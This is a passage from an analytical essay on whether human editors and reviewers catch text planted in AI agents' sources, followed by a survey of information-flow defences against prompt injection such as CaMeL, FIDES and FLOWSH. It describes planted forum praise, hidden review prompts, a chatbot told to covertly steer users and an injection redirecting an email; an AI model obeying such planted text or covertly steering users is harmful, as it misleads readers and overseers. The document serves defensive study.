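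Warnings can also reassure people. In *Are You Sure?*, participants who missed the attack despite the stronger warnings often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety".

The programmers had an advantage over an editor, because every fault contradicted a written requirement that they could reread. An editor checking an antivirus report has no list of the products that belong in it. The programmers also met a silent fault in a third of their tasks, so they didn't have to stay alert for long between faults.

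### Following the agent's path

A reviewer can stop something harmful without recognising the harm. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or fees that appear late. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others by watching a recording and deciding whether to let it continue.

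Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. (The paper's text gives 14 instead of 10, but its table doesn't support that.) With pre-ticked boxes, 80 percent of supervisors avoided the trap, compared with 33 percent of people working alone. Supervisors often just stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

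But supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulations, reporting no awareness of one in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Their attention had narrowed to whatever the agent was looking at. After the agent picked an item from a page, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones." The individual percentages are rough because there were only about 11 people for each design in each condition. Still, this narrowing matters when planted text removes something from a draft, because an editor who follows the agent's path through the market will never come across the product it dropped.

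The closest test of promotional text is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them towards those books. Of those who used the search page, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance, compared with 61.2 percent of those who talked to the chatbot.

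Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had favoured. They scored people on naming the right books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. Scores averaged 17.9 percent for the persuasive chatbot, 9.5 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, and 35.1 percent when they warned people in advance and showed "Sponsored" labels. Even with the labels, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book.

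Only 22.3 percent of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any steering, but those who did were right about 80 percent of the books they named. With the concealed version, 14.6 percent reported steering. Every group had sponsored books, so the study can't measure the false-alarm rate directly, but the search page gives a close approximation. Dividing the search page's overall score (2.9) by its accuracy among people who reported bias (24.4) gives about 12 percent who suspected something, and they mostly named the wrong books. By this estimate, the concealed chatbot aroused hardly more suspicion than an ordinary page of search results.

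An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found a similar gap between noticing a product and recognising an advertisement. Between 67 and 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands in a chatbot's replies, fewer realised that these were advertising, and about half of those asked about the "sponsored" icon had missed it. The participants weren't acting as editors, and the chatbot's operator, not a stranger, steered the replies. But the antivirus editor also has to recognise when praise in an AI system's fluent prose is promotion.

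### Journalists, doctors and referees

There is little evidence on professional editors. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional journalists revised AI-drafted scripts for short news videos. They left in six major errors, four of which came from the AI system. In one script, a character offered to start training his own railings. The editor asked whether this was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Many of the errors concerned style or length, and the reported figures don't show how many AI errors the journalists removed.

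Beginners who edited AI-drafted video descriptions for blind viewers caught obvious gaps but few wrong details. According to *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), most restored a missing instruction in a cooking video. Although they had the video to check against, only one of 13 corrected "turn the paper 45 degrees" when the video showed a quarter turn, and only two of 15 corrected a circle described in the wrong place.

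Newspapers also publish many AI errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 articles that a detector had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human-written. The check found at least one invented claim in 41 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. It covered only published articles. As with the ICML reviews, nobody knows how many errors were in the drafts or whether an editor had read them.

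Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages to patients are in a position closer to the editor's, because the message goes out in their name. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and others, in which 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the problem, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. Of the doctors, 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

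Reviewers have also missed about two thirds of the errors in papers written entirely by people. Long before chatbots, researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 of a journal's referees. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the referees found an average of about 2.6 to 3.0 errors per paper, or about a third at best. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the lower figure.

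Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

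One case is weak evidence, but in both examples the reviewer could compare the facts with something definite, such as what was said in the room or what treatment the patient received. The editor of the antivirus report has no such knowledge of the little-known product. *For the record* also warns that omissions are harder to spot.

### Whether anyone reviews at all

All of these experiments put a draft in front of someone. On GitHub, that often seems not to happen. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark or a like. They also compared agents with people in the projects that had pull requests from both:

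| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last row is the most important because it shows that, within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of changes, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to depend on which projects use them, and there is no sign here that maintainers accept a change without review because an agent wrote it.

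These numbers could understate or overstate how much people check. A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the data would show no review. But a comment of only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review. In the shared projects, about 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were orders to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a test, compared with under 2 percent on pull requests written by humans. Someone who gives such an order is participating but may not have evaluated the code.

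Still, human reviewers can catch faults only in the changes they examine. If 15.9 percent were the true share of changes that people examined, catching half the faults in those changes would stop about 8 percent of all faults, and catching every one would stop 15.9 percent.

Maintainers seem warier of some changes than others. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among the same 33,596. Maintainers merged these less often than other agent-written changes and took longer to decide. Siddiq and colleagues read the delay as closer scrutiny, though a request can also wait because nobody has opened it. Rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with mentions of security. A planted fault in a short, simple change to something routine would presumably get less attention.

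### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer misses most planted items, a publisher might use three. Suppose that each catches 8.6 percent, as in the basic version of *Are You Sure?*, and that their catches are independent. Then

P(all three miss) = (1 − 0.086)³ = 0.914³ ≈ 0.76

so about 76 percent still gets through. It would take 26 such reviewers to catch 90 percent.

Assuming that reviewers miss things independently is also too optimistic, because some items are hard for everybody. In the programming study, people resolved 8 percent of the silent faults in one task and 75 percent in another, an average of 41.5 percent. Three independent reviewers at that average rate would all miss a fault 20 percent of the time (0.585³). Using each task's own rate, all three would miss the hard fault 78 percent of the time (0.92³) and the easy one 2 percent of the time (0.25³), which averages 40 percent.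 The true miss rate is twice as high because the extra reviewers mostly catch the easy fault again.

Different reviewers can all miss the same errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so pooling different reviewers helped considerably, but the seven errors they all missed were all deletions. People also find omissions hard to notice, so an entire editorial team could miss that a rival product had been left off a shortlist.

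Human reviewers of the same draft have similar habits of mind, and they also see the same prose and cited pages. None of them can see hidden text. A second reviewer may also check less carefully if they know the first approved the draft.

False alarms add up as well. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 10 percent of clean drafts, and their mistakes are independent, 27 percent of clean drafts will get at least one flag (1 − 0.9³). Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 93 may have come with many of them.

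### Editors who expect a trap

People in most of these experiments had no reason to expect an attack, but a publisher can tell its editors exactly what to look for. The programmers nearly doubled their success after seeing their first results. They ran extra checks as often as before, in about 91 percent of tasks, but more of those checks were of the requirements, and they more often understood what they found. One participant had done worse than expected in the first round and started to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement.

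Training reviewers has had mixed results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four randomised trials with 616 referees, finds no effect of training on the quality of their reports. Results varied between the trials and the margin of error was wide, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trials measured the general quality of reports, not the number of planted errors found.

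Narrower training has worked. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained to use an online checklist for clinical trial reports found inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The checklist set out what a complete report must contain, which probably helps reviewers notice omissions in particular. A similar checklist for a product guide might include the market leaders, the source of each recommendation, and whether each product has been independently tested.

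I expect trained and forewarned editors to do much better than 8.6 percent, though none of these studies has tested them on planted text. Staying alert is harder at work than in an experiment, where participants have to stay alert for only 40 minutes after a warning and soon encounter a fault that justifies it. An editor could approve drafts for months without encountering a planted sentence, or at least without noticing one.

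### Would closer reading solve it?

Some evidence supports asking people to read more carefully. Programmers who resolved a silent fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, which could mean that they were reading and thinking. But the longer time includes repairing the fault, so part of the difference is a result of finding it.

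*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of a reviewer's effort, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. The reviewer could look up the facts behind a draft, and nine lookups covered every line. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three, and 100 percent with nine. The reviewer relied on comparing each line with an outside record, and without that record it caught nothing, however closely it read.

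That limits what an editor can gain from rereading the antivirus report, where the planted praise is one reasonable entry on a shortlist. The editor would have to open the forum thread and check who wrote the praise and whether anyone else agrees. A tool that shows each sentence's source could make this quicker, but the editor would still have to look beyond the cited pages to find a product that the agent had left out.

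Checking every line also has a price. In the same experiment, a lookup cost the reviewer 3 minutes and an error that escaped cost 10 hours, so nine lookups paid for themselves only if the share of faulty drafts, q, was high enough:

q × 600 minutes > 27 minutes, or q > 4.5%

If only one draft in 1,000 had a fault, complete checking would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted at least 450 hours. The AI reviewer responded to these incentives, making 7.2 fewer lookups per draft when its instructions put the error rate at 3 percent and the true rate was 30 percent. Busy editors who have never knowingly seen planted text have much the same reason to check less, and if they miss it when it appears, they will go on believing that the risk is low.

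## What a reviewer's approval vouches for

Readers rarely know how carefully an editor checked a text. They see a person's name or a magazine's logo on it, and they assume that somebody would have stopped anything badly wrong. When planted text gets past that person, approval can lend it credit it has not earned. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Readers trust a published text partly because a named person or body approved it.
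2. Approvers earn that trust only if they would have stopped text planted by an outsider.
3. The approver usually sees a draft with no mark of which words came from which source.
4. People seldom notice planted text unaided.

If all four are true, approval adds credibility without adding the check that readers assume.

How much approval should reassure a reader depends on two rates. Let d be the share of drafts with planted text that an editor stops, and f the share of clean drafts that the editor stops by mistake. Approval multiplies the odds that a draft contains planted text by

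(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drafts contain planted text and that the editor never stops a clean one. If the editor catches one of the ten, 999 drafts are approved and nine of them contain planted text, so the risk is 0.9 percent for an approved draft, compared with 1 percent before review. If the editor catches nine of the ten, the risk falls to 0.1 percent. If the editor stops planted and clean drafts at the same rate, approval is no evidence about planted text, though it may still be good evidence that someone checked the prices.

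### Taking responsibility

The first premise depends on readers being right to see approval as a sign of checking, but many rules treat approval mainly as a promise to answer for the text. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules, for example, an AI agent may not sign off a change. A person must review the code, certify its origin and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The Developer Certificate of Origin covers the right to submit code under the project's licence, not which web pages an agent read. If approval is mainly a promise to answer for the text, approvers who miss a planted sentence have still kept that promise as long as they accept the blame later.

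Such a promise is useful because readers know whom to complain to and the approver has a reason to be careful. But nobody can blame the editor of the antivirus report for the planted praise until someone discovers who wrote the praise.

Some rules also rely on approval as a check. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They can leave out the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission (2026) treats review or control as a separate condition from responsibility in its guidelines, so accepting responsibility is not enough. Someone must examine the substance of the text, and a spell-check or cursory approval does not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system substantively changes the text after approval.

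This exemption makes it more harmful when a reviewer misses planted text. The Commission counts consumer safety as a matter of public interest, so without the exemption the antivirus report could well need a label. If an editor reviews the report properly but overlooks the planted praise, it reaches readers with the editor's approval and without the label that might have made them cautious.

### Does it matter who supplied a claim?

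One could reply to the second premise that an editor's job is to judge whether a claim is true and belongs in the text, whoever supplied it. Journalists have long taken tips from people with an interest in the story, and a tip can be true even if a rival sent it. An editor who finds a product's score in an independent laboratory's published results doesn't need to know who first mentioned it online.

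An editor can check some claims without relying on the original source, but much of a product guide can't be checked this way. For example, "Users find it reliable" is misleading if the only enthusiastic user is the seller, and the editor has to look at the source to find out.

Peer review depends even more on whose opinion is being given. An area chair reads "this is an important result" as the referee's opinion. If a request for praise hidden in the paper produced that sentence, the chair is reading the authors' opinion of their own work. ICML's organisers had a related worry when they designed their rules. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports senior researchers' concern that delegating reviews to a model "undermines the trust of authors in the process".

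The second premise is therefore too broad. An editor who has verified a fact has earned readers' trust in it, however it arrived. For recommendations, testimony and judgements of quality, the editor also needs some way of noticing that they came from an outsider with a stake in them. Limited to these cases, the premise still covers the antivirus shortlist and the hidden requests for praise.

### What the approver can see

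Approvers see more than the text itself, since reports come with citations and many software projects ask contributors to disclose AI help. But these disclosures name the tool without listing what it read. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), which sets out the rules for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, gives "Assisted-by: ChatGPTv5" as a sample label. A maintainer can see from this label that a model helped, but not whether it relied on a stranger's comment.

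LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, asks for similar labels to help reviewers and "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". An earlier version of the Linux kernel rules also called for a label with the tool and model version, but the current version has no such section.

An approver can't learn how a text was produced by reading it more closely. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, point out that three reviews can read alike even though a model corrected the grammar of one, expanded the second from the reviewer's notes and wrote the third by itself. A conference may allow the first and forbid the third, but the finished text doesn't record how each was written. An agent's finished text likewise doesn't record which parts came from text planted in its sources.

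ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* is the best counterexample to the third premise. It requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. The conference's chairs can compare the versions, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. If praise appeared only in the final version, a chair could see that it was added with the model's help.

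The comparison would work less well if a reviewer had first asked a model to explain the paper and that explanation had influenced the "original" assessment. Still, the rule shows that the third premise describes current practice, which can change. Records that link a draft to its sources could make the premise false.

### The threat of punishment

The evidence for the fourth premise comes largely from study participants, who missed most of the attacks in one experiment but faced no penalty for missing them. An editor who could lose their job over a missed attack might catch many more.

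ICML offers a partial test. According to its instructions, every reviewer had to affirm on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy, and acknowledge that breaking it could get their own papers rejected, so they saw the threat as they submitted the review. The planted phrases still turned up in hundreds of reviews written under the ban on AI.

The phrases were about half as common there as under the permissive policy. The threat of sanctions may explain part of the gap, but so may the ban itself or differences between the people in each group. The threat didn't deter those who got caught, but it probably made others more careful, though nobody knows how many.

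Reviewers also focus on what they can be punished for. Under ICML's policy, they can be disciplined for any invented content in a review, so they have good reason to check every reference but little reason to question a bland phrase. In the EU, a publisher that breaks the labelling rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). It can avoid the fine by labelling the text or reviewing it properly, and an editor who does a proper review but misses planted praise has not broken the rule.

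### What current rules ask of approvers

Most current rules are broad enough to hold an approver responsible for planted text, but few mention it. The examples they give are mostly errors that the AI tool makes by itself.

ICML holds its peer reviewers "fully responsible for the entire content of their reviews", whatever tools they used. Read literally, this includes anything a stranger planted, though the policy mentions only invented content. Separately, ICML forbids authors to plant instructions in their papers and has its chairs run detectors. In February 2026, it repeated its exception for hidden prompts that only try to detect AI use. Reviewers who suspect a planted instruction should report it and review the rest of the paper as normal.

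ICLR's 2026 rules treat it as collusion when an author's hidden request leads to a positive AI-written review, and they hold both the author and the reviewer accountable. "Collusion" is an odd word, since the reviewer may never have known about the request. But the rule gives reviewers a strong reason to write their own reviews, which keeps planted praise out of the draft. Asking them to do that is more realistic than expecting them to recognise planted praise afterwards.

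**Open-source software.** Fedora says contributors are "vouching for the quality, license compliance, and utility" of what they submit, and whoever authorises a change is accountable for accepting it. LLVM requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated material before they ask anyone else to look at it. It also bans agents that post without human approval, which would rule out the unattended review agents that researchers have fooled on GitHub. LLVM says poor contributions waste maintainers' time. Neither project's policy mentions planted text, and a contributor who read a whole change in good faith but missed a backdoor would have complied with LLVM's reading rule.

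Wikipedia's volunteer editors voted on 20 March 2026 to ban creating articles with language models, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still lets editors use a model to refine their own writing, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own", and translation has separate rules. The guideline warns that models can change the meaning of a text so that its cited sources no longer support it. The rule also keeps out most planted text, though it doesn't mention such text, because claims that a model picked up elsewhere are not the editor's own writing. It can't stop a company from editing an article directly.

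**News organisations.** In 2023, the Associated Press told its staff to treat AI output as unvetted source material and to apply its usual sourcing standards. The rule was aimed at AI tools in general, but it is also a good one for planted text. A journalist who gets a claim from an unfamiliar source asks how the source knows. With an AI draft, the journalist has to ask this about each of the dozens of pages behind the text. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP now allows AI for early research and document summaries, that a journalist must review all the output, and that AI cannot replace checking sources.

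The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, warns about hidden text ("white text"). In response, it stresses judges' "personal responsibility for anything produced in their name" and tells them always to read the underlying documents. Reading a filing won't reveal white text, but a judge who has read the filing may still notice that an AI summary favours one side more than it should.

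Lawyers in England and Wales must ensure that the material they file is accurate and appropriate. The guidance on this duty gives unverified research and case citations from chatbots as examples, but doesn't discuss text that an outsider might plant in a lawyer's sources.

| Approver | Main duty | Does the rule cover planted text? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 reviewer | Answer for the whole review | Only in general terms; chairs screen papers for it | ICML |
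| ICLR 2026 reviewer | Answer for the whole review and disclose AI use | Yes, if a hidden prompt produces a positive review | ICLR |
| Fedora contributor | Vouch for quality, licence and usefulness | Only in general terms | Brooks |
| LLVM contributor | Read and review all AI-generated material | Only in general terms | LLVM |
| Linux kernel contributor | Review AI-generated code and sign off | Only in general terms | Linux kernel |
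| Wikipedia editor | Accept only refinements to their own writing | Not by name, but bars most of it | Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models |
| AP journalist (2023 rules) | Treat AI output as unvetted | Not by name, but sourcing standards apply | Associated Press |
| Judge in England and Wales | Read the underlying documents | Yes, hidden text | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
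| Lawyer in England and Wales | Ensure that filings are accurate | Only in general terms | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
| EU publisher omitting the AI label | Review the substance and check facts | Not by name; editorial control includes checking sources | European Commission |

The EU guidelines come close to requiring the right check. They describe editorial control as including "ensuring the trustworthiness of sources", so the antivirus editor would have to go back to the forum thread. But a publisher can qualify through human review instead, for which the stated minimum is only checking that the content is accurate.

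### A true claim with a hidden sponsor

Suppose the maker of the little-known antivirus product poses as a customer on the forum and writes that the product blocked every threat in an independent laboratory's latest test. The agent puts this claim in its draft. The editor checks the laboratory's results, finds the claim is true, and publishes it.

The editor has not been careless, and readers have learned something useful, but the planted text still shaped the report the way the company wanted. If six other products also blocked every threat, a report that credits only this one is accurate but misleading.

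The editor can fix that without discovering who wrote the post, by giving the test result for every product on the shortlist and checking whether the shortlist left out any other top scorers. The company's post would then have done little more than draw the editor's attention to flattering facts, as a press release does.

With a press release, though, the editor knows who wrote it. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline is based on readers' expectation that articles are independent of the people and companies they describe, and a magazine that advertises independent advice creates much the same expectation. One way to judge the case is to ask whether the editor would publish the same report after learning who wrote the post. If so, the hidden sponsorship did readers no harm. If the editor would have cut the claim or looked harder at the product, readers were relying on an independence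 the report didn't have, even though every sentence in it was true.

Most editors would probably keep the test result and drop any "customer" praise that came with it, which seems right. When they approve the text, they can vouch for the result because they checked it, but not for how the product got onto the shortlist unless they know who brought it to the agent's attention.

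## Labels that follow untrusted text through an agent

An editor could vouch for more of a draft if every part that came from an untrusted source were marked. Programmers have been able to do this in ordinary software for decades. *Taint tracking* labels data from an untrusted source and copies the label to everything the program computes from it. *Information-flow control* adds rules about where data with a given label may go. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976, and tools such as TaintDroid later used taint tracking to monitor what smartphone apps did with private data.

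### Three lines of code

The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. A result takes the least trusted label among its inputs, so if a program computes z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ (read "join") picks the less trusted of two labels: T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U. Each sink has a limit, which is the least trusted label it accepts. A value v may pass only if

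label(v) ⊑ limit(sink)

where ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". Here is the rule at work, with a limit of T on publishing:

```
intro = read_file("editor_intro.txt")
post = fetch_page("forum_thread")
publish(intro + post)
```

The editor wrote the file, so *intro* gets the label T. Anyone could have written the forum thread, so *post* gets U. The combined text in the last line has the label T ⊔ U = U, which is over the limit, so the software blocks its publication. The software would have published *intro* alone.

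The software gives honest and planted posts the same label without analyzing their text to detect attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by wording a post more cleverly. This is the main advantage of labels over filters, which a well-worded passage can get past.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed trust label, which lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces of data merges their lists. Secrecy labels list permitted readers, and combining data keeps only the readers who appear on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

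Taint trackers that follow copied data have long missed text that only influences a decision, such as a forum post that affects which of the editor's two introductions gets published. Costa and colleagues explain that a rule strict enough to prevent all such indirect influence would block too much to be practical.

### A language model in the middle

Anyone can see that the published text in the three-line program combines two inputs. But any word of a language model's output may depend on any word of its input, so Costa and colleagues label the output with the join of all the input labels.

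Suppose that an agent writes the antivirus report from ten pages, nine of them trusted and one a forum thread. Then

label(draft) = T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

The whole draft is labeled untrusted. If only four of its 40 sentences drew on the thread, the other 36 are labeled untrusted unnecessarily. A label listing possible writers wouldn't distinguish them either, because every sentence would get the same list of ten pages.

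One advantage of this over-marking is that the draft gets the label U even if the thread only led the agent to leave out a rival product. However, the editor can't tell from the label where to look.

It would also appear on most drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in ten is untrusted and that each report uses ten pages picked independently. The share of reports with at least one untrusted page is

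1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and with 30 pages per report it is 96 percent. If 10 drafts in 1,000 contain planted text, all of it from untrusted pages, then the ten-page reports include about 650 marked drafts, of which 10 (1.5 percent) have planted text. Without any labels, the editor already knew that the risk was 1 percent.

One remedy, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and others, is to find which inputs actually influenced the output and regenerate it from those alone. If the antivirus report comes out much the same without the forum thread, the agent can write it from the other nine pages and label it T. This won't work when the thread is the only page that mentions a product in the draft, the case editors most need to know about.

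### CaMeL: plan first, read later

The label on a model's output depends on what the model has read, so another remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Willison proposed this in 2023, using two models. One plans and has tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model without tools. Google DeepMind built on the idea in CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

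Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder and says Bob's address is in the last email.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
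2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to the second model. That model can return an address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is no more trusted than the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient's tag against a rule. If the address isn't a known and trusted one, it can ask the user.

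The last two steps fix a flaw that DeepMind found in Willison's original proposal. In that proposal, text in the email could get the second model to return an attacker's address, and the program would then send the message there. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an injection that reaches the second model in CaMeL can only alter the value of a variable.

An antivirus report written this way would follow a plan such as "search, open ten pages, extract each page's recommendations, assemble the draft". Text in a forum thread couldn't add a step that emails the magazine's files to a stranger. But the planning model also can't revise the plan after seeing what the pages contain. A good researcher who discovers that two rival products have the same owner will look into it, but CaMeL could do so only if the plan had allowed for it before the first search. *CaMeLs Can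 Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan includes loops and branches written in advance, and an isolated model describes what is on the screen.

### FIDES: hide what would lower the label

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model react to what the agent finds. Each piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label. The planner's conversation has both labels too, and starts out trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether adding it would make the conversation less trusted. If so, it stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner might see an email's date, with placeholders for the subject and body.

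The planner can pass a variable on without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents and put the answer in a new variable. It can also read the variable itself, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks consequential actions such as payments. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against that tool's rule. A rule can set different requirements for different parts of a call, such as requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allowing its body to come from a web search.

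FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule might accept such an answer even for a consequential action, because a stranger can then influence only one bit of information. That is reasonable for checking whether an email contains a meeting request. It is much less safe for a product guide if the question is whether a product belongs on the shortlist, because the product's maker could get it listed by influencing that one bit.

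### The early results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, together with attacks hidden in the data. Against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. The protected agent also finished fewer tasks:

| Tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o, unprotected | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, unprotected | o1, FIDES |
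|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

Performance dropped most on the banking tasks because many of them tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to prevent that, and it can't detect when the user wants it. Performance dropped less in most settings with o1, the stronger model, partly because it handled the variables better. Both models are now long out of date.

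CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but that prompt injection is not fully solved because users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of approving exceptions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

### Successors in 2026

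Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because an unprotected agent in real use would have to ask a person before every risky action. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES with a planner that knows the labels and rules and can plan around them. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

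PRUDENTIA also lets the user *endorse* data, which changes its label from U to T. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Endorsement would be risky in research, though. If an editor glanced at the forum thread, saw no commands in it and endorsed it, the planted praise would also be labeled T.

Labels can also be too coarse. A shop's web page contains the shop's own text alongside reviews that anyone can write, so one label for the whole page is wrong for part of it. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) have site owners label individual page elements, and their browser agent hides the untrusted ones from its planner. They tested it on 28 linked mock websites, assuming that an attacker controls everything a model writes once it has read planted text. No attack succeeded with any of five models,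 including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agent completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the ordinary tasks. The design relies on site owners to add the labels and keep them correct.

The newest of these systems, *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), covers the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. It tracks which files and websites each command actually opens, and holds back the command's changes until it has checked the labels. It stores each label with the file itself, so the label survives from one session to the next. If an agent saved a stranger's tip about a museum café in March, the note would still have the label U in June.

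FLOWSH also applies labels too broadly. It counts a file as read if a command merely opens it, and it gives each website a single label, so a maintainer's release notes on GitHub get the same label as a stranger's comment.

Kim and colleagues ran FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on office-style tasks such as triaging bug reports and planning a week's work. None of 40 attack runs succeeded, even without an approver. The agent completed 58.8 percent of ordinary task runs without an approver and 88.2 percent with a simulated approver who never made a mistake. An unrestricted set-up that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe completed 96.1 percent. FLOWSH made 1.2 approval requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the unrestricted set-up.

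CaMeL checks its rules only when the agent is about to act, so a plan can fail at the last step after the agent has done a lot of work. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs. It maps every path the agent could take through the program and tests each rule on all of them. A publisher could use this to require that no path reaches "publish" before "editor approves". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had recommended replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because features of Python make plans hard to analyse in advance. This kind of check can prove that the plan includes the approval step, but not that the editor will notice planted text.

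### The draft is an allowed channel

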